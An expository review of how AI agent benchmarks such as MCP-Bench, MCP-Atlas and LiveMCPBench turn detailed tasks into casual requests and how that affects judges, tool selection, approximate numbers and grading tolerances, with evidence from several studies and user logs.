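An agent has up to 20 rounds for a task. In each round it plans a set of tool calls and reads a summary of the results. At the end it writes an answer. Three automatic checks measure the share of its calls that name a real tool, the share that fit the tool's schema, and the share that run without an error.

The judge model, o4-mini, gives the remaining scores. The task completion score covers how much of the task the agent fulfilled and how well tool outputs support its claims. The tool use score covers the choice of tools and the accuracy of the inputs. The planning score covers whether the agent respected dependencies and worked efficiently, with independent calls in parallel. Because the order of the criteria can affect the scores, o4-mini scores each run five times with the criteria in a different order, and the benchmark averages the results. The overall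 score is the plain average of four parts: the automatic checks, task completion, tool use and planning.

The judge is given the casual request, the detailed original, the dependency analysis, the agent's answer and a summary of the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues instruct it to allow for other valid interpretations of the casual request and to score task completion and tool choice against the detailed original.

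Showing the judge a hidden detailed version of the task gives it a fixed list of requirements, so it doesn't have to decide for every run what a complete answer would contain, and it is less likely to overlook an omission. Wang and colleagues add that the detailed version lets the judge check whether the agent respected the necessary dependencies between tools. This causes no trouble as long as the casual request implies every item on the list. When the request leaves something open, the judge must either accept a different interpretation or enforce the original.

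### A portfolio with two sets of weights

The portfolio request shows how such a conflict can arise. A student has three assets with expected returns of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10, and a covariance matrix, which describes how the returns vary together. The student wants the matrix inverted and the result multiplied by the returns "to see what portfolio weights pop out", and then wants to check that the weights sum to 1.

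With the student's figures, the weights sum to about 3.19, not 1. An agent can report this and stop, or it can divide each weight by 3.19 to get a portfolio that someone could hold.

| Interpretation | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the product as it comes out | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.33 | 3.19 |
| Rescale it so that the weights sum to 1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

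Both interpretations are defensible. The student described the calculation without any rescaling, but clearly expects weights that sum to 1.

The paper doesn't print the original task for this request, so suppose the original tells the agent to report the unscaled product and its sum. An agent that reports only rescaled figures then differs from the original on two of the seven results the student lists. If the judge accepts the agent's interpretation as valid, all seven results are complete and the agent earns a 9 or 10 for fulfilling the task. If the judge holds the agent to the original, it has completed five of the seven, or 71%, which earns a 7 or 8 on the prompt's scale. If the original had instead asked for rescaled weights, an agent that reported the raw product would lose the marks. Neither agent can find out which version the judge has. A careful agent might report both sets of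 weights, but the judge's instructions treat unrequested explanation as a flaw.

Fulfilment makes up one eighth of the overall score, so a difference of two points out of ten moves a task's overall score by 0.025. That hardly matters on one task, but if it happened on most tasks, the effect would be about as large as the 0.023 gap between the second and third models on the leaderboard.

The same request contains a mistake that the filter missed. The student worries that the determinant of the matrix might be zero, in which case the matrix would have no inverse, and proposes to increase the whole matrix by 0.1% until the determinant is safely nonzero. That cannot work, because scaling a matrix whose determinant is zero leaves the determinant at zero. The determinant is about 0.00054, so the matrix has an inverse anyway. But the student also worried about a "really small" value without saying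 how small is too small. The request therefore supports either scaling the matrix or leaving it alone, and the two choices give slightly different figures.

Output formats can cause a similar conflict. The generation prompt requires o4-mini to define a format in the original task, and the rewriting prompt requires it to hide the task's structure. The judge must count missing JSON (a structured data format) as a failure if and only if the task explicitly required it. If only the original requires JSON, whether a plain-text response fails depends on which version the judge takes to be the task.

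Some evidence suggests that the hidden version affects how the designers judge failures. Wang and colleagues attributed 21.5% of GPT-5's planning failures on single-server tasks to incorrect task decomposition. Their examples include "skipping required tools" and "replacing mandated tools with inappropriate ones". The rewriting rules remove tool names from the request, so any such mandate presumably came from the original task or the dependency analysis. Some of these failures may be real mistakes, since an agent can choose an unsuitable tool whether or not another was mandated, but an agent that reached the right result with a different tool has not failed the user.

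A designer who wants to keep the hidden version could label each of its requirements as stated in the request, recoverable by the agent, or neither. The judge would then score only the requirements that are stated or recoverable. A check that takes less work is to have the judge score each run twice, once against each version of the task, and have a person review the tasks where the two scores differ most.

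### How far people agreed with the judge

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues had three people review its scores and rate their agreement as 0 (disagree), 1 (partly agree) or 2 (fully agree). The average rating was 1.43. It was 1.24 without the shuffling and averaging, and 1.09 when the judge had no explicit scoring criteria, so both features seem to help.

The paper gives only the average, 1.43, so the reviewers could have fully agreed with anywhere from 43% of the scores, if they partly agreed with all the rest, to about 72%, if they rejected all the rest. The paper also reports that the judge's scores differed from human scores by 0.14 on average, but it doesn't state the scale.

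The reviewers were checking scores the judge had already given, and people tend to agree with existing scores more than they would if they scored the work themselves. The 50 tasks for the judge experiments came from a web search server and a time server, so they were probably simpler than the benchmark's multi-server tasks. The paper does not explain whether the reviewers worked from the casual request, the original or both. If they had the original, their agreement would not show that the judge scores other valid interpretations of the casual request fairly.

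The team also tried other judges. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.48, at more than three times the price of o4-mini, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini reached only 0.95. Wang and colleagues take the similar results for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 as a sign that their judge is not strongly biased towards OpenAI's models, but all the agents in that experiment were OpenAI models. To detect favouritism, they would have needed to include agents from other companies and check whether the two judges ranked them differently.

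### The 2025 scores and the missing comparison

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.749, ahead of o3 with 0.715 and gpt-oss-120b with 0.692. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came last with 0.428. The ICLR version adds no models and reports the same overall scores, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

The overall score is also a poor measure of how well a model understood the request. Automatic checks carry a quarter of the weight, and even Llama 3.1 8B averaged 92% on them. They account for more than half of the points in that model's overall score, but only a third of GPT-5's. The task fulfillment score separates the two models more clearly, at 0.677 for GPT-5 and 0.261 for Llama 3.1 8B.

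These marks are a judge's ratings, not shares of tasks solved. Under its instructions, the judge should start from a 4 or 5 unless it has strong evidence for a higher mark, and most runs should score between 4 and 6. A middling mark may therefore partly reflect strict marking.

Wang and colleagues report results only for the casual wording, so their results can't show whether performance holds up when the wording changes. They nevertheless consider the results "informative about agents' robustness to realistic user queries". Neither version of the paper has a run on the original tasks, and the README in the code repository lists only the same 20 overall scores. Given the published figures, GPT-5 might have scored 0.9 for fulfilment on the detailed tasks, in which case the casual wording would account for a large loss. It might also have scored about the same on both versions, because the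 tasks need long chains of tool calls in any wording.

The comparison would need no new tasks, since the judge already receives both versions of each one. For runs on the original, detailed wording, the judge's prompt would need a small change, because it currently states that the agent never saw that version.

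## Leaving out tool names and steps

Few users know the names of an agent's tools, so designers who want a casual request usually remove those names first. How much this lowers the agent's performance depends on how the agent finds its tools.

In many benchmarks, the agent sees every tool's description from the start, so a request that names a tool only saves the agent from having to match the user's goal to a description. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), which describes an agent with specialised tools for repairing Android apps that fail to build, has indirect evidence that this matching is easy when there are few tools. When the researchers replaced the tools' names with labels such as `tool_A`, the agent's first-attempt success rate went from 74.0% to 73.5%. When they masked key words in the descriptions instead, it fell to 63.4%. This suggests that agents choose tools mainly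 by their descriptions, although the researchers changed the tool definitions rather than the request.

Other systems have too many tools to fit into the context. The agent or a separate program searches a catalogue and loads a few candidates, and the agent can't use a tool that the search fails to return. A request that leaves out the tool's name therefore also leaves out the best search term. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a YouTube video as an MP3. The search may miss the right tool because its description refers to extracting audio tracks, even though an agent that saw this description would probably recognise the tool.

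### The same tasks with and without names or steps

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrieval Bridge*, measured how leaving out tool details affects the search for tools. They had GPT-4o rewrite requests from ToolBench, a 2023 collection of requests for 16,464 online functions, without those details. They then searched the catalogue with both versions of 1,100 test requests and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how near the top the right tools appeared. The table gives the scores for the 400 requests that need several tools from one category.

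| Search method | How it works | Original request | Vague request | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 18.7 | 9.3 | 50% |
| TF-IDF | Matches words | 39.3 | 24.6 | 37% |
| AdaEmbedding | Compares meanings | 37.6 | 29.5 | 22% |
| ToolRetriever | Compares meanings, trained on ToolBench | 77.8 | 54.0 | 31% |

The rewriting prompt also tells GPT-4o to replace technical terms with everyday words, so missing names don't account for all of these losses. In one of the prompt's examples, a user organising a gaming tournament wants statistics on top players in popular games "like Dota 2 and World of Tanks". The vague version mentions only popular games, but the list of correct tools still includes one for each of those two games. No search method could identify those games from the vague version.

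Much of the loss can be recovered. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues trained a small language model to turn vague requests back into specific ones before the search, and this raised BM25's score in the table from 9.3 to 19.6, slightly above its score on the original requests. On requests that need tools from several collections, it recovered only about half of the loss. The model learned from pairs of original and vague requests in the same dataset, so it may have learned patterns specific to ToolBench as well as a general skill. Search is also hard when requests haven't been made vague. The search models in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) all found less than 52% of the right tools in their top ten results, and the researchers think one reason is that requests and tool descriptions share few words.

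A good ranking doesn't guarantee a completed task. *ToolPlanner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did measure completion, on 100 tasks written at five levels of detail. With one standard method, GPT-4 gave a meaningful answer to 71% of the requests that only described the user's situation, 68% of those that named the tools and 41% of the detailed originals. Tool names are unlikely to be the cause. In one example, the least detailed version asks for a hotel near the centre of Barcelona, while the version with tool names is harder because it also asks for traffic details.

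A closer comparison sets requests that name only a category, such as travel tools, against requests that name the tools themselves. Seven of the eight systems did better with the tool names, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But the requests with tool names can also include more detail about what the user wants, so the names may not explain the whole gain. The strongest general model tested was a GPT-4 from 2023, so newer models may behave differently.

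### A test with one direction removed

*From Simple to Impossible* (Lovin and Wallsten, 2025) comes closest to a clean test of a single step. At the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, Lovin and Wallsten asked six web-browsing agents to get broadband data from the US Federal Communications Commission. They ran each of four prompts 25 times per agent, except that one agent did not run the last prompt.

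| Prompt | What the user wants | Directions | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The latest fiber data for Iowa | Web address, and "click the 'Download' button" | 52% |
| B | The latest fiber data for Iowa | Web address | 46% |
| C | All the fiber data for Iowa | Web address | 0% |
| D | Yearly gains in fiber availability, 2022 to 2024 | Web address and dates | 0% |

Prompts A and B differ in the instruction to click the button and slightly in the web address. Their success rates differ by six points. The estimated loss in Lovin and Wallsten's regression is 8.6 points, with a p-value of 0.214, so it could easily be chance. With 150 runs per prompt, the data are also compatible with a true loss of about 15 points.

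How successes are counted matters more than whether the request tells the agent to click the download button. Agents often got the right file, then downloaded it again or opened it, and these runs count only as partial successes. If they are included, agents succeeded in about 81% of runs with the instruction and 87% without it. This makes sense because an agent that can see the button has little need for the instruction.

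A direction might have helped with Prompt C, where most runs fetched only the latest release and only Google's agent opened the menu that lists older dates. Lovin and Wallsten did not try a version that pointed out this menu. They conclude that detailed instructions matter much less than task complexity, but their evidence comes from removing a direction that agents did not need. The newest agents they tested date from autumn 2025, so the success rates are out of date.

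A stronger test would give the agent the whole plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers give web agents subgoals written by people and measure how many the agents complete. This shows whether an agent fails at planning or at carrying out the plan.

None of these experiments removes only the tool names and then measures whether the agent completes the task, so there is little matched evidence on tool names alone.

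### How selection errors add up

Even a small chance of choosing the wrong tool can matter in a long task. Suppose a task needs five tools, one wrong choice ruins the result, and the choices are independent. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time would succeed in about 95% of runs (0.99⁵), and one that chooses correctly 95% of the time would succeed in about 77%. Naming the tools in the request would raise the first agent's success rate by at most 5 percentage points and the second's by at most 23.

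Real agents can recover from some mistakes because a wrong tool often returns an error or an obviously irrelevant result. If the second agent corrected half of its wrong choices, it would end up with the right tool 97.5% of the time and succeed in 88% of runs.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, gives an idea of where current agents fall on this scale. Experts wrote its 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. The requests name no server, tool or parameter, and a second reviewer checked them for leaked names. For each task, the agent sees an average of 15 tools and needs about four.

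In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on ad controls, as well as the start date and locality of the campaign with the highest engagement rate in "our own online database". The agent has 12 tools. It needs one that searches arXiv, a repository of research papers, and two for Notion, an app for notes and databases. The other nine include tools for Slack messages and website registrations, so the database is fairly clearly in Notion.

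The request does not list any steps either, but an agent can work out part of their order from the tool schemas. For example, the tool that queries a Notion database needs the database's ID, which the agent can get from the Notion search tool. Leaving out a step like this makes the task only slightly harder.

In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2% of the tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 79.1%. A language model assigned each failed run one main cause. Across 20 models and roughly 6,900 failures, the most common causes were stopping too early (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining evidence wrongly (12.0%). Choosing the wrong tool caused 9.0%.

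That is about 3% of all 20,000 runs. With four tools per task, it means that agents chose the right tool about 99% of the time, like the better agent in the constructed example. The estimate leaves out wrong choices that the agent later corrected, and some failures with another label may also have involved a wrong tool. For Claude Opus 4.7, wrong tools caused 1.7% of failures, or fewer than one run in 200. Naming the tools in the request could hardly have raised its score by preventing such mistakes.

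Tool names might also help some agents by making it clear that the task requires a tool. In 10.5% of the failures, the main cause was that the agent had not used any. For OpenAI's o3 Pro, this was the main cause of 40.1% of failures, or about 22% of all its runs. An agent that answers from memory when the user asks about "our" campaigns might use a tool instead if the request mentioned Notion.

Bandi and colleagues report no runs with the tool names supplied, but others could do the experiment because half of the tasks are public, along with their tools and a correct sequence of calls. A researcher would only need to add to each request a sentence naming the required tools and run both versions.

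### Searching a large catalogue

LiveMCPBench has 95 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or summarising the news, and 527 tools on 70 servers. The agent starts with two tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs the tools it finds. The agent writes its own query, and the search returns the five tools that match it best, based on the descriptions of both the tools and their servers.

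The published rules for task writers do not forbid tool names, but the examples describe the results the user wants. In one, the user asks for a PDF report on trends in a Chinese reading app, with a word cloud, and specifies the file name and folder.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 71% and GPT-5 53%, while most of the other nine models completed between 30% and 50%. These are 2025 models, so the error analysis is more useful today than the ranking. Human annotators reviewed failed runs by the two Claude models and found that in 50% of them the agent had written a sensible query but the search had missed the right tool. In another 13% the query itself was poor, for example because the agent looked for a single tool that could both summarise the news and make a PDF. In 18% the agent misused a tool that the search had found.

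Mo and colleagues also varied the number of tools that each search returned. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 79% to 64% when the search returned one tool instead of five, and stayed at 79% when it returned ten. Apparently the agent can often pick the right tool from a short list even when the search ranks another one first. Naming the tool in the request would help most when the search doesn't return it.

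More recent evidence suggests that tool search need not reduce accuracy. OpenAI introduced tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, the model receives a short list of the available tools and loads a full definition only when it needs one. OpenAI tested this on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers enabled and found that it used 47% fewer tokens than loading every definition into context, with the same accuracy.

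When searching for tools, an agent in LiveMCPBench has to guess what tools might exist and how their descriptions are worded, whereas GPT-5.4 can look at a list first. MCP-Atlas also has a fairly small catalogue, with 220 tools compared with 16,464 functions in ToolBench. Leaving out tool names is therefore likely to hurt performance most when the catalogue is huge and the system searches it with the user's own words.

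### What distractor tools add

Designers can make tool choice harder without requiring a search by adding distractor tools that the task does not need. MCP-Bench, for example, adds ten distractor servers to each task, with more than 100 tools in total. An agent that knows the right tool's name can ignore the distractors, so they matter mainly when the request omits tool names.

The number of distractors probably matters less than their resemblance to the right tool. An agent that has to invert a matrix won't choose a tool for looking up the nutritional values of fruit. Two web search tools are easy to confuse, but either may do the job. Distractors are difficult when they look right but are wrong. Airtable and MongoDB, two other database services in MCP-Atlas, would fit the phrase "our own online database" as well as Notion does. If they were available in the advertising task, the request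 would still be solvable, but the agent might have to look inside all three to find the campaigns.

*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of distractor tools. The benchmark has 178 tasks, adapted from existing collections of user queries, and simulated versions of 141 real tools. For each task, the model gets a list of tools, usually 20, that includes the right ones and distractors. Some distractors are unrelated to the task, and others are easy to confuse with the right tools. In tests of three models, scores fell slightly as the list grew, although DeepSeek-V3.2 did a little better with 20 tools than with 10. Bandi and colleagues leave a similar experiment on MCP-Atlas to future work.

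The number of tools a task needs had a much larger effect. Overall scores in MCPAgentBench ranged from 48.1 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 71.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models averaged 91% on everyday tasks that needed one tool, 71% on those that needed two in sequence and 50% on those that needed more. If each of two tool calls independently succeeded 91% of the time, the average for two would be about 83%. The further drop to 71% presumably comes from passing results from one tool to the next.

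### Credit for another route

When a request no longer names a tool or a step, more than one route may be acceptable, and agents do take different ones. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, compares the commands in successful runs with those in the reference solution. In the median case, only 21.4% of the commands used in either appeared in both. A grader that required the reference commands would have failed most of these successful runs.

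The benchmarks differ widely in how much their requests reveal about tools and steps. For *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 600 requests that avoid mentioning tools. This benchmark, included in the table, is unrelated to the similarly named MCPAgentBench.

| Benchmark | Tools available per task | What the grader checks | An agent that takes another route |
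|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | 527, through search | A list of key points, against the answer and the tool calls | Can pass, unless a key point prescribes a step |
| MCPAgentBench | Usually 20 | Tool names and, where only one value is right, inputs | Fails |
| MCP-Atlas | 6 to 37 | Facts in the final answer | Gets full credit |
| MCP-AgentBench | About 128 in tasks with several servers | The final answer, against a reference answer | Can pass |

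MCPAgentBench has the strictest rule. It edited its tasks so that each has a unique solution, which makes exact matching fairer, but only if the edits excluded every alternative. A second score also requires the calls to have the same order and timing as the reference. On everyday tasks that need two independent tools, GPT-5 got 74% on the main score and 0% on the stricter one. It got 0% because it called the tools one after the other instead of at the same time, which would have given the user the same result a little later.

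MCP-Atlas avoids this problem by checking only facts. The grader gives each expected fact full, half or no credit, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the total. In the advertising task, the facts include the paper's title and the campaigns' start dates. The reference sequence of calls doesn't affect the score, but the language model that diagnoses failures uses it, so Bandi and colleagues warn that the failure labels may reflect the task author's choice of calls.

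LiveMCPBench falls in between. Mo and colleagues want the judge to accept different routes, but people wrote the key points while solving the tasks with particular tools. For the PDF report, their list includes creating a Word document and converting it to PDF. The user asked for neither, and a strict judge could fail an agent that produced the PDF directly. DeepSeek-V3's list, written from the request alone, contains only what the user wanted. Most judge models agreed with human graders more often when they used model-written lists, although DeepSeek-V3, the default judge, did better with human-written ones.

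Anyone who removes a tool's name from a request must also check the grader. Wu and colleagues treat a named tool as an instruction, so an agent that uses a different one has disobeyed the user even if its answer is good. Their data includes three hotel tools with a total of 60 functions, and they accept any of the 60 when a request mentions only the category. If the user cares which service supplies the answer, the request should name it.

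## Replacing exact values with approximate ones

An agent can find a missing tool name in its list of tools, but if a rewrite changes 147 to "around 150 or so", the agent can't recover the exact number unless the environment contains it. The phrase comes from the prompt that Wang and colleagues use to write MCP-Bench's casual requests. It fits 147, 150 and 153 equally well, and a tool that expects a whole number will accept any of them without an error.

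### Two rules for numbers in MCP-Bench

The MCP-Bench paper says that the casual version keeps every numerical value in domains that need precise inputs, such as scientific computing and unit conversion. The rewriting prompt, however, recommends words like "roughly" and "about", and reserves exact values for when they are "truly necessary", such as in calculations and IDs. The prompt also has a `calculation_requirements` slot, which may add stricter rules for some servers, but the paper does not print the text that fills it.

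The portfolio request follows the stricter rule and gives every return and covariance exactly. The request about the 60-year-old patient gives her laboratory values exactly but approximates her weight and height ("roughly 80 kg and 165 cm tall") and her systolic blood pressure ("around 150"), although all of these figures go into calculations.

A rewrite can make a number approximate by adding "roughly", with or without rounding it. Suppose the rewritten request says "roughly 80 kg". If the original task said 80 kg, an agent that ignores "roughly" will get the reference answer. If the original said 81.5 kg, an agent that uses 80 will be slightly off even if it calculates correctly. A script that compares the numbers in the two versions would detect the rounding but not the added "roughly".

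### A patient close to a threshold

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. At 80 kg and 1.65 m, the patient's index is 29.4, just below 30, the usual threshold for obesity. It reaches 30 at 81.7 kg, which most people would probably accept as "roughly 80".

The clinician asks for three other results that depend directly on weight. The table uses standard formulas and keeps the height at 165 cm.

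| Result | At 78 kg | At 80 kg | At 82 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 28.7 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| Body surface area (m²) | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| Creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function (ml/min) | 61 | 63 | 65 |
| Drip rate (ml/h) | 118 | 120 | 122 |

Only the body mass index crosses a widely used threshold. The clinician asks for the number, not a category, so a sensible grader could accept any of the three values. But if the original task also asked whether the patient is obese, 80 kg and 82 kg would give opposite answers, and it would be impossible to tell from the request which is right.

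In this request, the clinician later happens to ask for the drip rate "for an 80 kg patient", without any hedge, which gives the agent a good reason to use 80 throughout.

### When an approximation is harmless

An approximation is harmless if every value in its plausible range leads to the same accepted result. In one MCP-Bench request, the user asks for a national park within "about" 200 km of Denver by road. Rocky Mountain National Park is just over 100 km away and the next nearest is more than 300 km away, so the answer is the same whether the limit is 180 or 220 km.

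A plausible range can change a ranking as well as cross a threshold. Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two rental cars for a trip of about 300 km. One costs €60 with unlimited distance, and the other costs €30 plus €0.10 per kilometre. The second car is €2 cheaper at 280 km and €2 more expensive at 320 km, so a grader that accepts only one car is testing a guess about the distance.

Identifiers can't be approximated, even when they look like numbers. For example, the web app request in MCP-Bench needs Python 3.10. A rewriting model that rounded this to 3.1 would name a much older version of the language.

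Dates can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues require relative dates, such as "next 7 days", which keep a task from going out of date and are exact for an agent that knows today's date. But in the news classifier request, the user asks first for papers from the last three months and later for papers from "roughly the past three months". If a paper published 95 days ago reports a score six points higher than the best open model's, the recommendation to the user's boss will depend on whether the agent applies the three-month limit strictly and leaves that paper out.

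A designer can look for such cases by running the reference solution at both ends of the plausible range. Testing the ends is enough if the result only rises or only falls as the value increases. Otherwise the designer also has to try values in between.

### What the designer can do about a harmful one

The simplest remedy is to keep the exact value in casual prose. "She's 80 kg and 165 cm tall" sounds no more formal than the version with "roughly", and a clinician who can quote a cystatin C level to one decimal place has probably weighed the patient too. However, the task then no longer tests how the agent handles a rough figure. Given a rough weight, a helpful agent might point out that a BMI of 29.4 is just below the threshold and that two more kilograms would change the category. It has much less reason to do so when the weight is exact.

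The designer can also move the exact value into the environment. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the patient's data from 118 clinical requests into a database of hospital records. The request stays vague, but the agent can look up every input, and the benchmark measures what share of the required inputs it retrieves correctly. This takes more work because the team had to build the database and link each task to a patient. It also makes the result depend on how well the agent queries a database. The models did this poorly over several steps, so a wrong result may come from a bad query rather than a misunderstood request.

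Another option is to accept any reasonable assumption that the agent states. If the agent writes that it assumed 82 kg, the grader calculates the index for 82 kg and checks the agent's arithmetic against that. The grader needs code or a judge model to extract the assumption. It also needs a limit on which assumptions count as reasonable, because otherwise an agent could assume 60 kg and pass.

Dropping the item loses little, because the patient's request would still contain plenty of other calculations. It may also be fairer than leaving the item vague, because a vague value can mislead an agent more than a missing one. But dropping every item near a threshold removes the cases where precision matters most.

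The remaining choice is to score with a tolerance, which requires a decision about what "roughly" covers.

### How far "about" stretches

*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has 291 tasks in which an agent puts together a basket of goods from a simulated shop. In 88 of them, the shopper gives a budget of "around" some amount in Chinese yuan. To set the tolerance, the team showed 35 people such requests and asked for the lowest and highest payments they would still call "about" the stated amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above, so the benchmark allows 15% either way, or 5 yuan if that is more.

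The range starts from the cost p of a hidden basket that proves the task can be solved:

p − max(0.15p, 5) to p + max(0.15p, 5)

The benchmark then rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, in steps that depend on the price. For example, a hidden basket that costs 298.14 yuan gives a range of 253.42 to 342.86, which becomes 250 to 350, and the shopper says "around 300".

This method can set different spending limits for tasks that state the same budget. A hidden basket that costs 304.50 yuan also produces a budget of "around 300", but its upper limit rounds up to 360. An agent that spends 355 yuan would therefore pass one task and fail the other. Other designers can easily avoid this flaw by calculating the range from the 300 that the agent sees.

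The 15% range also applies only to budgets. For a weight of 80 kg, it would allow anything from 68 to 92 kg, so the patient's body mass index could be between 25.0 and 33.8. A designer needs a separate range for each kind of quantity, ideally from people who use such figures at work.

### A tolerance for body mass index

Suppose that clinicians take "roughly 80 kg and 165 cm" to mean within 2 kg and 1 cm. With weight w, height h in metres, and possible errors a and b, the lowest and highest results are

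lowest = (w − a) / (h + b)²

highest = (w + a) / (h − b)²

For this patient, the lowest body mass index is 78 / 1.66² = 28.3 and the highest is 82 / 1.64² = 30.5. The grader should accept any index between them.

A quicker way to estimate the range when errors are small is to add the percentage errors, counting the height twice because the formula squares it. The weight contributes 2.5% and the height 2 × 0.6%, for a total of 3.7%. That is about 1.1 points either side of 29.4, which gives the same range.

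A tolerance must be smaller than the mistakes the test is supposed to catch. The formula for creatinine clearance multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. An agent that forgets this step gets 74 instead of 63, which is 18% too high. A blanket tolerance of 20% would accept this answer, but a tolerance calculated from a 2 kg error in weight is only 2.5% and would reject it.

A numeric tolerance can't help with a yes-or-no question whose answer changes within the range. If the task asks whether the patient is obese, the grader has to either accept both answers or require the agent to say that the figures are too close to the cutoff to tell.

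### How agents fill in imprecise inputs

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) introduces WildAgtEval, a benchmark that tests agents on tools with awkward rules and unreliable results. One parcel-tracking tool requires the carrier's code before the order number, as in "UPS-16", but some agents sent just "16". A door-locking tool requires the device's name as well as its number. When a user asked to lock the garage door opener, agents sent "16" instead of "GarageDoorOpener_16".

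Averaged over ten models, accuracy was 66.3% without such format rules and 58.5% with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 24 points, while one of the large Qwen3 models lost 2. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may lose less.

These mistakes differ from a wrong guess about a patient's weight because the agent had the information it needed. The user had named the device, and the format rule was in the tool's description, although the descriptions of all the tools ran to about 34,000 tokens. The parcel tool also returns an error message if the carrier's code is missing, so the agent can notice and try again, whereas a medical calculator that receives 80 kg instead of 82 kg just returns a plausible result. A rewrite can therefore shorten "UPS-16" to "order 16" as long as the agent can find out which carrier has the parcel.

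Wrong values may also be more common than wrong formats. *Agent Seer* (2026), which describes a system for generating test scenarios from tool specifications, sorted 360 flawed sets of tool inputs by their worst fault. The worst fault was an inaccurate value in 223 sets and a wrong format in 35. Optional inputs with unclear meanings were particularly difficult.

When a required value is missing altogether, models often make up a plausible one instead of asking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites this finding from NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear user instructions.

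The easiest way for an agent to handle an approximate number is to use it as if it were exact. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) treats this as correct. In one example, a user wants the potted plants watered for "about 10 minutes", and the corrected tool call sets the duration to 10. Few people would object, since nine or eleven minutes would work just as well.

Models interpret words without a number less predictably. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how Claude Haiku turns words like "slightly" and "somewhat" into numerical settings. The model kept coarse differences in strength but lost finer ones. When it could see the current setting, that setting influenced its choice more than the user's word did. The experiment covered only one model in one domain. Still, if a designer replaces "raise the temperature by 2 degrees" with "make it slightly warmer", the task's check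 should probably accept any modest increase.

ComboShoppingBench provides the most direct evidence on approximate numbers, because it words budgets in three ways and assigns the wording by a formula that works like a random draw. Across all agents, the final payment fell within the accepted range in 87% of runs when the shopper gave both limits, 85% when the shopper gave only a maximum, and 49% when the shopper said "around" an amount. The agents could evidently stay within a range when they knew its limits, so the vague wording probably explains most of the difference. But each basket appears with only one wording, so the three rates come from different baskets.

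In 36% of the runs with an "around" budget, the agent spent less than the benchmark's lower limit. Many agents apparently treated the figure as a maximum, which is understandable when the shopper also asks for the best use of coupons. Li and colleagues defend the lower limit by arguing that a much cheaper basket may contain worse or fewer products. But their survey asked what people would call "about" the stated amount, not what they would be happy to pay. A shopper who budgets around 300 yuan and gets everything on the list for 240 may be delighted, yet the benchmark would count the run as a failure. Since a separate judge already checks whether the basket meets the shopper's needs, the designers could drop the lower limit and rely on that judge to catch baskets that are cheap because something is missing.

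## Comparing rewritten requests with what users write

ComboShoppingBench asked 35 people what they meant by "about". Benchmark designers can study most other features of casual requests by looking at what people have already typed to agents. The features worth counting are the length of messages, the details they leave out, the files and tools they name, the number of goals they combine, and what users add later. Most of the evidence below comes from programming, where developers have published records of their sessions.

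### Finding the user's words in a log

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, with 229,000 user prompts, from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a program that records sessions and had agreed to publish the records, so they are early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the program. Sessions in which the user threw away all the agent's work are missing from the dataset.

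Text that a log attributes to the user may have been written by software, so a designer who doesn't check for this may end up imitating a machine. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) took the first request from each session in an early version of SWE-chat and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or a bug fix. They then had to remove 871 of these, including 523 that were plans written by the coding agent Claude Code and 221 in which a program called Conductor had wrapped the prompt in its own text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which captured what coding agents send to their models, found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also put some of their own text into messages marked as the user's.

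### What real requests leave out

Kim and colleagues compared the remaining 718 requests with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. These tasks are based on GitHub issues, which developers post to report bugs or request features. GPT-5.4 labelled the information in each text.

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes that state the desired behaviour | 5% | 74% |
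| Bug fixes with steps to reproduce the bug | 9% | 67% |
| Bug fixes that describe the software environment | 3% | 26% |
| Feature requests that give a motivation | 9% | 96% |
| Requests with only the problem or the wanted feature | 64% | 2.5% |

The tone differs as well. GPT-5.4 classed 87% of the real requests as casual and 94% of the benchmark tasks as formal.

The difference in length is smaller than these figures suggest. Real requests average 1,427 characters, or roughly 250 words, while the averages for four coding benchmarks range from 1,672 to 2,776 characters. Averages are a poor guide because a one-line request with a long error message pasted in counts as long. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that over 80% of the 2,801 prompts in one software project's logs had 100 words or fewer. The agent in that project loaded background documents in advance, so the developer had less to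 explain. Benchmark designers should compare the full distribution of lengths and count pasted text separately.

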